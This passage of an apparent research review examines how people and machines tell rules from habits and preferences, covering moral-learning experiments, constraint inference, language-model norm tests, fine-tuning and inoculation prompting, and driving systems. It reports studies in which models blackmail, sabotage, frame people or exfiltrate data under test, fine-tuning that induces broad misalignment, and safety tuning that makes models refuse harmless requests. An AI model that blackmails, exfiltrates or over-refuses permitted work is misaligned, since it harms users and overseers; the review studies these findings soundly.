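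Scobee and Sastry's algorithm uses the same arithmetic when it bans a route that no demonstrator took, although it predicts that many would have taken it if it were allowed. But Nichols's learner starts with examples labelled as violations, while the algorithm has only the demonstrators' behaviour.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, apply the size principle to distinctions in moral rules, such as that between doing something and allowing it. A rule against littering normally forbids dropping a wrapper but not walking past one someone else dropped. If every known violation involves dropping litter, this narrower rule explains the examples better than one that also forbids leaving litter on the ground. Nichols also uses statistical learning to explain why people come to believe that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. Constraint-inference algorithms build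 in a similar assumption when they look for the smallest set of bans.

Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* that people also use the degree of consensus about a moral claim as evidence of whether it is true for everyone or only relative to a group.

### Ribbons on an island

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants from two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. The group that the violations would come from made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the population, depending on the condition. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon, so participants could not infer the rule from the behaviour itself.

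The researchers told participants that the island had rules and asked them to work one out. A video then labelled each of four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, "This is against the rule". Participants judged whether other islanders were breaking the rule, including another ribbon-wearer from the same group and one from the other group. They also judged a ribbon-wearing visitor called a Zorg. Then they wrote down what they thought the rule was and repeated the task with hats.

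The table shows how often adults applied the rule to each wearer of a ribbon or hat. The last column shows how often a purely statistical learner would apply it to the other group if it started with a rule for one group and a rule for everyone as equally likely.

| Share of islanders in the group with violations | Same group | Other group | Visitor | Other group, statistical learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
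| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% | 6% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% | 29% |

Adults were most likely to limit the rule to one group when that group was small, as the size principle predicts, and their written answers followed a similar pattern. When all the islanders belonged to one group, 72 per cent applied the rule to the visitor too.

The researchers then ran the 20 and 80 per cent conditions with 120 children aged five to eight. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 33 per cent of usable answers limited the rule to the small group, compared with 18 per cent for the large group. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, though they showed some sensitivity to group size when they described the rule in their own words.

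Children can use similar statistics to infer preferences much earlier. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, preschoolers and 20-month-olds watched someone take five toys of one kind from a container, and inferred that the person liked that kind when the selection was unlikely to be due to chance. Partington and colleagues suggest that children may learn norms differently from preferences, because they readily extend a norm from one person to others but treat a preference as personal.

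The island experiment shows how people judge how broadly a rule applies once they know it exists. It doesn't test whether they can tell a rule from a taste, because the researchers announced that there was a rule and pointed out the violations.

### Where do the starting assumptions come from?

Adults and children extended the island's rule to others much more often than the statistical learner did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior assumption that rules apply widely. A learner needs some assumption of this kind to generalise. If it gave equal odds to every conceivable rule, the size principle would favour a rule that forbade only the four cases in the video.

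But no single prior assumption accounts for the adults' answers. To match them, the prior odds in favour of a rule for everyone would have to be about 240 to one when the violators' group was 20 per cent of the island, 10 to one at 50 per cent, and only about two to one at 80 per cent. The adults' answers therefore shifted with the evidence in the direction the formula predicts, but much less than it predicts. They may not have treated the four violators as a random sample, since the video showed them one after another from the same group.

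Researchers also disagree about where such assumptions come from. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss an experiment in which a single violation was enough for people to infer that a rule forbade causing an outcome but not allowing it. One example is little statistical evidence, so people must already have expected this kind of rule. Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn to expect it because most of the rules they have met before were of this kind. Their proposal is plausible, but the expectation could also be innate, and the single-violation result fits both explanations.

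Another objection is that emotion may lead people to a moral rule before they reason about it. Nichols and colleagues contrast their account with theories that base such judgments on emotion, and with others that propose an innate moral grammar. Partington's experiment shows that people can learn a rule's scope without much emotion, since a ribbon provokes little. It can't show how much emotion contributes when a child learns that hitting people is wrong, because the child sees someone cry as well as seeing the violations.

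Direct instruction is also part of moral learning. Rottman (2017) noted that earlier studies had shown other people's words affect children's moral behavior, but that there was no experimental evidence on whether those words change what children believe is right or wrong.

### Which cues remain in a recording?

Recorded demonstrations keep some of the cues that people use and lose others.

| Cue | What people tend to infer from it | What remains in recorded demonstrations |
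|---|---|---|
| Options the person passed up | A liking for what the person took, unless something blocked the alternatives | Only the options and obstacles that the recorded situation includes |
| Cost the person accepted | A stronger preference | Usually time and distance, but seldom discomfort or effort |
| Repetition by one person | A habit, if something brings habit to mind | Yes, if the recordings identify the person and cover enough time |
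| Agreement between people | A norm or a widely valid rule | Yes, if the recordings identify different people |
| Speed and hesitation | Habit or strong preference if quick, deliberation if slow | Only if the recordings keep accurate times and the pauses |
| Signs that the action was deliberate | A rule, especially to young children | Sometimes on video, but not in a list of positions and movements |
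| What people say | A norm from "we always", a preference from "I feel like" | Only with sound or a transcript |

Timing is easy to record, but the same timing can have more than one explanation. Participants in the doorknob experiments took a quick action as a sign of habit. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, treat a fast decision as a sign of a strong preference. Both readings are reasonable, so a courier who turns into the street without slowing down could be acting out of habit or out of a firm dislike of the cobbles. A pause at the gate would count against habit, but it wouldn't show whether the courier was thinking about the sign or the trolley.

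People often use general knowledge to fill gaps in what they have observed. Roth and Marsella (2026), in *Theory of mind on demand*, asked 40 people in Britain to describe the habits, preferences and other mental states of people including their mother, their best friend and bus drivers in general. Participants inferred both habits and preferences from behaviour. For example, one person concluded that a friend preferred blonde women because all his girlfriends had been blonde. When participants had no behaviour to draw on, they relied on the person's role or invented a plausible detail, such as that a bus driver prefers being at home because he misses his family.

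General knowledge of this kind would help someone watching the courier guess that trolleys rattle on cobbles or that office courtyards are often private. A program trained only on routes lacks this information. A recording with sound might capture the reason, if one courier told another "I can't stand those cobbles" or "they don't let us through there".

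## What do language models infer from behaviour they watch or are trained on?

Language models that watch a group can often work out its rules, but they also mistake harmless customs and personal quirks for rules. A related problem arises in training, because the examples often fit both a narrow pattern and a general policy. Stating a reason for the behaviour can change which of the two the model learns, even if that reason had nothing to do with the original behaviour.

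A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, so it has some of the general knowledge that people use to interpret behaviour. A developer can show it behaviour by describing the behaviour in the prompt, the text that the model responds to. This leaves the model unchanged. The developer can also train the model on examples, which changes its weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute its output, and so can affect anything it does afterwards.

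### Finding a hidden rule

The most direct test of what language models infer from watching is *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which puts a model in control of a newcomer to a simulated café where the other agents follow an unstated rule. The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary rules so that a model could not already know them. One lets agents leave only by the left door, another lets them move only on even-numbered turns, and others make them queue in a zigzag. When an agent breaks the rule, a red cross marks it for one step.

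The newcomer has 200 steps to run errands, watch the others and write down its best guess at the rule. At least one other agent ignores the rule, so the newcomer can see violations. It then has to act on its final guess in new episodes, without revising it. In these episodes the shortest path always breaks the rule, and the newcomer succeeds only if it finishes its errands without any violations.

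| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new building |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when it was told the rule, so most of its failures came from not finding the rule. The three models' developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

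The human figure shows that people could solve the tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it doesn't show how well a typical person would do. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, or about four attempts per rule, and the researchers counted only the best attempt at each. If every attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 94 per cent of the time.

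The prompt also includes a request to guess the rule, so the newcomer knows that there is one. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would recognise a rule without being told to look for one.

### A custom that nobody enforces

One follow-up test resembles the courier's problem more closely. Li and colleagues took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time, and gave all the background agents an extra behaviour unrelated to the rule. Depending on the rule, the agents all left by the same door or all paused after every step. Nobody punished agents for doing otherwise, so the extra behaviour was a custom.

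GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules but did worse on the other two, which each forbade the use of one door. According to the paper's main text, the model never identified the extra behaviour as the rule. But according to the appendix, when the bottom door was forbidden, the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the agents' pauses and missed the door rule.

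The model never wrote that agents must pause after every step, but it still inferred a rule from a custom, which is the mistake that matters here. A robot would make a similar mistake if it saw couriers stop at the corner to chat and concluded that they were giving way to one another.

The test is also too small to show how common the mistake is. It covers one model and eight rules, which the researchers chose because the model had a perfect record on them. Some of those scores would probably have dropped in a second round even without the custom, since a perfect record can include some luck.

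### Moves that nobody punished

The models' guesses improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Constraint inference relies entirely on watching people comply, so the models made little use of the only evidence that ordinary demonstrations contain.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model kept this guess until it received a penalty for its own move.

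In NormGym every violation brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to disprove the guess. Even a learner that expected a sanction for only one violation in 20 should have dropped the guess, because if it were right, the chance of 173 violations in a row going unpunished would be about one in 7,000. The model's memory covered only the last ten steps, but at about three such moves per step, it still included around 30 of them.

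The way the researchers presented the evidence may explain part of this. They told the newcomer about its own sanctions in the written prompt, but showed sanctions on others as marks in the picture. A model that reads text more reliably than images would then learn more from its own violations than from those of others. People who took the test mostly reported relying on what others did, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

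The models' final guesses also contained many false rules that the success rates don't reflect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, but 43 per cent of the separate rules in its final guesses were not part of the true rule and did not follow from it. In one case it correctly described how to queue, then added a required exit route and forbidden areas. The test did not penalise these additions as long as the newcomer could finish its errands. In a real building, they would make a robot avoid useful routes for no reason.

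Li and colleagues also tried to teach a small model the skill directly, training it on 33 of the rules and testing it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent at best, but the model still almost never revised a guess after watching others. The result may not apply to larger models.

### Copying personal quirks

A custom that everyone shares is hard to tell from a rule, but one agent's quirk should be easier to distinguish because the other agents don't share it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reading the Room* that language models copy such quirks anyway.

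In these experiments, a newcomer discusses exam questions with two established agents. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as including a star or writing "plok" for "therefore". Otherwise they reply "No response." There are 48 such rules. The newcomer benefits from learning them because the others' reasoning helps it answer more questions correctly.

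Even a version of Claude Sonnet could not learn the rules from a memory of the last ten discussions. The researchers therefore added a second model, which studied past discussions and edited the newcomer's messages to fit the rule. They tried three models in this role, with four kinds of instruction. Messages followed the rule about 69 per cent of the time with the best model, Gemma 4 31B, and about 35 per cent with the other two.

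The researchers then gave individual agents quirks that nobody enforced. Editing models that followed the rule better also copied the quirks more, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning symbol. The editing model's description of the rule also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish", all of which were quirks.

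Some of the instructions made the editors likely to copy quirks. One told the editor to make the message consistent with the patterns in earlier discussions, which include quirks. Another asked for the rule but supplied only messages from agents who followed it. With two others that also used the newcomer's experience of rejection, the editors copied fewer quirks, though still many.

Rejected messages that contain neither the rule nor the quirks don't help the editor much, because it can't tell which of the missing features mattered. It could learn more by comparing the two established agents, since both follow the rule but each quirk belongs to only one. It could also leave out one feature at a time and see whether the other agents still answered.

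Wynn and colleagues next gave copying a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and the editor knew about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B as editor, the newcomer's accuracy and how often it followed the rule both fell by more than half. The researchers contrast this with a 2016 experiment in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

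GPT-5.6 Sol coped with a shared custom on most of the rules in NormGym, while the editors here copied quirks freely. The two studies used different models and different sanctions. The red cross in NormGym marks the exact move that broke the rule, as in the simpler sanction-based algorithms, while the refusal to answer used here applies to a whole message with many features.

### One set of examples, two lessons

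Developers often train a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights to make a set of example responses more likely. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. The training objective does not specify how far the model will extend a pattern beyond the examples.

In a July 2026 experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model on maths problems with the final answer in a box. The examples were equally consistent with boxing only the answers to maths problems and with boxing every answer. The researchers then asked the model for gift advice, facts and technical instructions, and counted how often it boxed its answer.

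| Training examples | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| Boxed maths answers alone | 10.3% |
| With a sentence saying "I always" box the final answer | 94.5% |
| With that sentence, but no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| With a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set | 62.5% |

The model mostly learned a pattern about maths from the examples alone, but it learned a general policy when the sentence was added. This is partly because the model learns to write the sentence itself and then tends to act consistently with it. However, the model also boxed answers outside maths when the sentence appeared at varying points in the training responses, so the effect did not depend on the sentence coming first.

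The neutral sentence doesn't mention boxes, but it accounts for 52 of the 84 percentage points that the stated policy added. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, and the researchers don't know why any of them worked. Without the neutral sentence as a comparison, they might have attributed the whole increase to the stated policy's meaning.

The researchers call the sentence a reason, but it only indicates how widely the policy applies. A robot trained with the sentence "I always go round the courtyard" might go round every courtyard in town without learning anything about the cause of the behaviour.

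A second experiment in the same paper did vary the motive. The researchers trained a model on advice that involved animals, such as how to deal with pests. One version justified the advice partly by concern for the animals, while another made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. On new questions, training on the first version led to answers that showed more concern for animals. A model can therefore learn different things from the same recommendations, depending on the motive given for them. However, the score measured concern in the model's answers, so some of the difference may come from copying how the training answers talked about animals.

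Models can also pick up an unstated general outlook. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set reflected one of six beliefs, including being incapable and being lovable, but words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies. The models then took a questionnaire about other matters, such as how they would cope with a problem or explain an event. They chose answers that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

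The effect was weaker when the researchers presented the same sentences as someone else's thoughts. In one model, the shift fell from 22.0 points to 16.5. Related beliefs were also hard to separate. Training on reactions that stem from a belief that one is unlovable increased answers expressing worthlessness even more than answers expressing being unlovable. Clinicians who sorted the answers also confused these two beliefs most often. A learner may therefore detect that a pattern has an underlying cause and still choose the wrong one of two similar explanations.

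### Training on explanations

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested whether explanations help a model apply ethical rules in new situations. They used tests that tempt a model to reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted temptation in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

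They next generated responses with more ethical reasoning by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The new responses demonstrated the same choice as before but also explained it. Training on the best set of them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

The most efficient training examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, hardly resembled the tests. They produced the same improvement as the larger training sets with about a twenty-eighth of the text. This suggests that the model learned something more general than how to behave in one type of test.

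The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the new responses may have been better in other ways. The most important step in the advice examples was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. A rewrite can change the advice as well as the reasons given for it. The neutral sentence in the boxing experiment is another reason for caution.

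Developers can also explain the principles before showing any examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In Model Spec Midtraining, Chloe Li and colleagues likewise train a model on synthetic documents first, then fine-tune it on responses that follow a written specification. In one version, the specification was a philosophy of impermanence, intended to make the model less self-interested.

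De la Fuente and Conmy tested two released models of this kind, one with the document stage and one without. The tests gave each model an opportunity to commit murder or carry out exfiltration (secretly copying something out of a secure system). The average rate of misbehaviour was 4.3 per cent with the documents and 12.3 per cent without. All of the improvement came from exfiltration, which fell from 20 per cent to zero, while the murder rate was higher with the documents, at 8.7 per cent compared with 4.7.

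The document stage also seemed to make the effects of training last longer. The researchers trained both models further on unrelated, harmless examples. At its worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, compared with 39 per cent for the other. The comparison used only one training run per model, so the exact difference is uncertain.

### Explaining a behaviour away

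The opposite technique uses an explanation to stop a behaviour from spreading. Two groups introduced it in October 2025 under the same name, inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. The training answers were identical in both cases, but the instruction gave the model another explanation for the Spanish.

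Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training it on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had a similar effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such examples as signs of ill intent. They also used their method here, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The model then gave harmful answers much less often but still showed the narrow behaviour from the examples.

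The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Fine-tuning changes the weights most when the model gives the examples a low probability. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general. Similarly, if there is a sign at the gate, someone watching the courier no longer needs to suppose that the courier dislikes cobbles.

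The instruction has to describe the behaviour well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score restaurant reviews on examples in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience largely prevented the model from learning this false connection. Instructions that named a different feature, such as food, worked much worse. In another task, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an instruction far less effective.

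Later work found that the unwanted behaviour can return. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave harmful answers again under several other prompts, which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarises evidence that a prompt resembling the training instruction can bring back the behaviour, even if the prompt is literally harmless or means the opposite of the instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related method that uses an invented word.

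So the model has learned the behaviour but tied it to a type of prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) links the behaviour's return to how similarly the trained model represents two prompts internally, which can differ from how similar their wording is. A robot trained this way to take a detour at a no-entry sign might also take one at a sign saying couriers are welcome.

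### Does a stated reason reveal a motive or supply one?

In these experiments, the stated reasons supplied a motive. De la Fuente and Conmy wrote the sentence about boxes themselves. Kutasov and colleagues got ethical explanations by instructing a model to reason in a certain way, so we can't learn from them why the model had resisted temptation in the earlier responses.

The clearest case with human behaviour comes from Wichers and colleagues. They selected replies from a Reddit debating forum that were both persuasive and abusive, and trained a model on them with added instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response". Nobody had given that instruction to the people who posted the replies, who had their own reasons for being rude. Four of the five instructions still made the trained model less abusive than one that was only asked to behave well after training.

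A reason can therefore change what a model learns without being true. This is useful to a developer who already knows what the model should learn, but it is a problem for someone who wants to find out why a courier goes round a courtyard. If an annotator adds "crossing is forbidden" to the records, the robot will probably learn a ban, whereas "the cobbles are unpleasant" will probably teach it a dislike. When the examples are refusals, a reason that is too broad could make the model refuse too often.

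The examples rule out some explanations. An instruction about food failed in the restaurant task because it didn't predict which reviews had high scores. Similarly, "the courier is in a hurry" would be a poor explanation for a long detour. But a sign and a dislike of cobbles both predict the detour, so if an annotator chooses the wrong one, the examples can't reveal the mistake.

The courier's own reason would be better evidence than an annotator's guess, but it could still be wrong. A courier who has gone round for years out of habit might mention the cobbles because they are the most obvious explanation. To find out whether a model can detect such a mistake, researchers would need demonstrators whose motives they knew. They could then attach true reasons to some records and false ones to others, and test the trained models in situations where the motives lead to different actions.

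## What goes wrong when a habit is learned as a rule, or a rule as a preference?

A machine that learns a habit as a rule turns down useful actions. One that learns a rule as a preference breaks it when the stakes are high, and can also keep avoiding the forbidden action after the rule is lifted. Researchers have produced both mistakes in simulations, where they know why the demonstrator acted. The evidence from real roads is weaker because, although cars with driver-assistance systems have run red lights and stop signs, US investigators have not published a cause.

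This report has already described some false rules, such as bans on tiles that no walker had a reason to visit and a queueing rule that a language model inferred from pauses. The next one is harder to avoid because it appears even when the demonstrator is an expert and the algorithm works perfectly.

### A heavy car's caution

Suppose an expert drives a heavy car through a forest without hitting a tree. We want the learner to conclude that hitting trees is forbidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that constraint inference recovers a larger set, made up of every state from which this particular car could no longer avoid a tree. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube of the failure. A state can include the car's speed and direction as well as its position.

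Suppose a tree has fallen across a track too narrow for swerving. The heavy car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared at most. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 50 metres, so a competent driver is never within 50 metres of the tree at that speed. A nimbler car that brakes twice as hard needs only 25 metres.

| Distance from the tree at 20 m/s | Heavy car | Nimble car | Rule learned from the heavy car |
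|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Can stop | Can stop | Allowed |
| 40 m | Will hit the tree | Can stop | Forbidden |
| 20 m | Will hit the tree | Will hit the tree | Forbidden |

The middle row shows a false ban for the nimble car. The car could stop with 15 metres to spare, but the learned rule makes it slow down as early as the heavy car.

The proof has two steps. Call the set of crashes F and its tube BRT(F). A driver who never crashes never enters the tube, because every state in it leads to a crash. A driver who stays out of the tube never crashes, because the tube includes the crashes themselves. Therefore

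best behaviour that avoids F = best behaviour that avoids BRT(F)

and safe demonstrations can't show which of the two sets the driver had in mind.

The second step works out which set the algorithm returns. In the idealised version, the program first trains an agent that knows the goal but has no constraint. It then scores each state s by

c(s) = log(ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s))

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. Under the maximum entropy model, the unconstrained agent visits every state at least occasionally. The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. It is finite everywhere else, provided that the expert visits every safe state now and then.

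That condition fails when the demonstrator has a habit, because the score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. The formula would give a courtyard that a courier avoids out of routine the same score as the last few metres before a tree. The researchers acknowledge that the condition is difficult to guarantee in practice, and note that demonstrations of many tasks cover more of the map.

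They tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle while an outside force pushed them. One car had roughly twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. They trained expert drivers that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and applied Kim and colleagues' method for learning one constraint from many tasks. They also computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver.

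The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from its demonstrations was larger too. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself, so the learned constraint appeared to match the obstacle. The researchers point out that earlier work mostly used agile systems, which made it seem that constraint inference finds the true failure. The learned constraints matched the tubes only approximately, because the 200 journeys did not cover the whole space.

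The claim about moving a rule between machines rests on argument, since the researchers did not train an agile car with the clumsy car's rule. The argument is sound for the case in the table, because if the only way to the goal runs through the falsely forbidden region, the agile car has no permitted route.

Moving a rule the other way, from a very nimble car to a heavy one, does no harm in theory. The rule forbids little more than the tree itself, but a heavy car that plans its whole journey, accounting for its own brakes, will still slow down in time. One that only checks whether its present position is allowed would brake too late.

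*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* also argues that a rule learned from a moderately agile car would make a clumsier one too cautious. This doesn't follow if the more agile car can do everything the clumsier one can. In that case, if the more agile car can't avoid failure from some state, neither can the clumsier one, so the rule doesn't keep the clumsier car out of any state it could safely enter.

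The researchers suggest recording experts operating several different machines, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. This would remove the heavy car's extra margin, but not any custom that all the drivers shared.

### Copying the last action

Behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring rules or rewards, can produce a habit that the demonstrator never had. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program whose input includes the dashboard learns to predict braking from the light and makes little use of the view of the road. Once it is driving, the light comes on only after the program brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. A program whose input leaves out the dashboard has less information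 but drives better.

The researchers call this causal confusion, because the program treats an effect of braking as its cause. To correct this, their method learns several possible accounts of what causes the driver's actions, then chooses between them by asking an expert or trying them out.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) described a related fault, the inertia problem, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated cars sometimes stopped and then failed to start again. A recording of someone waiting at a red light shows why. If the wait lasts 30 seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the driver stays put in about 299 frames and moves off in one. A program that always stays put when its speed is zero would predict the driver correctly in 99.7 per cent of these frames, but it would never leave the junction.

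The driver in that recording was obeying a rule and would have moved as soon as the light changed, but the program learned something closer to a habit. You couldn't tell this from its score on the recordings, because it makes only one mistake per red light.

A program that learns to drive by imitation can drive worse when it is given several past frames. It needs them to judge how fast other cars are moving, but they also show what the driver has just done, and the program can learn to repeat that because it is usually a good guess. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called such programs copycats. They trained a program to discard surplus information about the driver's previous action while keeping what it needed to choose the next one.

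Newer systems don't necessarily rely too heavily on past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied robots controlled by diffusion models, which produce a movement by gradually refining random noise. They found that these robots often made too little use of the connection between past and future actions, and that training them to predict their past actions as well as their next ones improved their performance. Whether a program copies inertia therefore depends on how it learns as well as on what the driver did.

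### Refusing what only looks forbidden

Language models trained on examples of refusals can learn too broad a prohibition. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions mixed with varying numbers of safe replies to dangerous requests. A few hundred such replies made the models much safer, but with too many, the models also refused harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones.

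A question about how to kill a frozen computer program uses the same verb as a question about killing a person. A model trained to refuse the second kind of question could learn to refuse harmful requests, or to refuse any request that contains alarming words. The examples alone don't show which is intended, just as boxed answers to maths problems don't show whether to box every answer. The researchers varied the number of safety examples, so they could link the extra refusals to the training set. The models were small and dated from 2023, so the quantities are unlikely to apply to current models.

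### A dislike that outlives its rule

The opposite mistake is to learn a rule as a preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a limit on behaviour can look exactly like a penalty, and measured what happens when a learner relies on this and ignores the limit.

The simulated expert moved around a grid of 36 squares, and one move in ten did not go where it intended. Two squares gave a reward of 0.5 and the rest gave none. The expert could spend at most 2 per cent of its time in each of two restricted rectangles, with later steps counting for less. These limits were soft constraints, like the porter's ration of crossings.

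Some learners knew the limits and had to find only the reward. Others assumed that the expert could go anywhere. Within each group, one learner correctly assumed that only squares on the edge of the grid could carry a reward, and the other allowed a reward or penalty on any square. The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards, first with the limits in force and then without them, and measured how far each agent fell short of the best possible score.

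| What the learner assumed | Loss with the limits | Loss without the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits known, rewards only on the edge | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Limits known, rewards anywhere | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Limits ignored, rewards only on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

A loss of 0.59 is large on this scale, since the best squares give a reward of only 0.5 per step. The loss can exceed 0.5 because the score also includes the maximum entropy model's bonus for varied behaviour. The learner in the last row spent about 14 per cent of its time differently from a free expert, compared with about half a per cent while the limits applied.

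Of the two learners that didn't account for the limits, the more flexible one did better while the limits were in place, presumably because it could penalize the restricted squares directly. When the limits were removed, it kept the penalty, went on avoiding squares that the expert would now have used, and did worse than the other learner.

More data would not have helped, because every learner in the table already had the expert's exact frequencies. In another test, the researchers gave the learners between 10 and 10,000 recorded journeys and capped the total size of the rewards. Learners that ignored the limits copied the expert's behaviour poorly. The researchers suspect that, under the cap, rewards alone could not fully explain what the expert did.

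In the experiment, the robot was too cautious after the limits were lifted. In Yue and colleagues' grids, the rule stayed in force while the goal became more valuable, and the same kind of learner entered forbidden cells. A penalty fitted to one set of conditions can therefore be too strong or too weak in another.

### Drivers who roll through stop signs

US traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but many drivers only slow down. A learner trained only on their driving would reasonably conclude that stopping is optional.

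In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because a function called "rolling stop" let them pass through some junctions with stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour when nobody else was near. This is the best-known case of a car doing this, but the behavior was not learned from drivers. Tesla's engineers had designed the function, treating the rule as something that convenience could outweigh. The company disabled the function with a software update.

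Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. From version 12, which reached most customers in 2024, Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on videos of human driving. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Tesla developed this approach and reports that more than 95 per cent of people creep through stop signs.

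Suppose 95 drivers in 100 roll through a stop sign and a program copies them. If it reproduces their frequencies, it rolls through 95 times in 100. If it always takes the most common action, it never stops fully, so it obeys the law less often than the drivers it learned from. Inverse reinforcement learning does no better. Under the maximum entropy model, it infers from those frequencies that rolling is worth about 2.9 points more than stopping, but not that a full stop is legally required.

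Developers can change the examples instead. According to Isaacson, human reviewers graded Tesla's videos, looking for what a five-star Uber driver would do, and the company trained on the videos they picked. This meant Tesla did not simply copy the average driver. But a five-star rating reflects good service, and a passenger might well prefer a gentle roll through an empty junction to a full stop.

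A program that copies frequencies would stop 99 times in 100 only if the developer weighted each recording of a full stop about 1,900 times as heavily as each recording of a rolling stop. The developer would also have to learn which of the two is right from the traffic code rather than from the drivers.

Even then, the selected examples could mislead. Drivers are more likely to stop fully when another car is coming, so busy junctions would be overrepresented in a collection of full stops. A program trained on it could learn to stop for traffic but still roll past the sign when the road is clear. This would be causal confusion again, and measuring the rate of full stops on similar recordings wouldn't reveal it.

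### What investigators have found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2025. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes, not of rolling stops. Stop signs are also within the scope. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a list of questions sent to Tesla that December, includes a feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" in its definition of the system.

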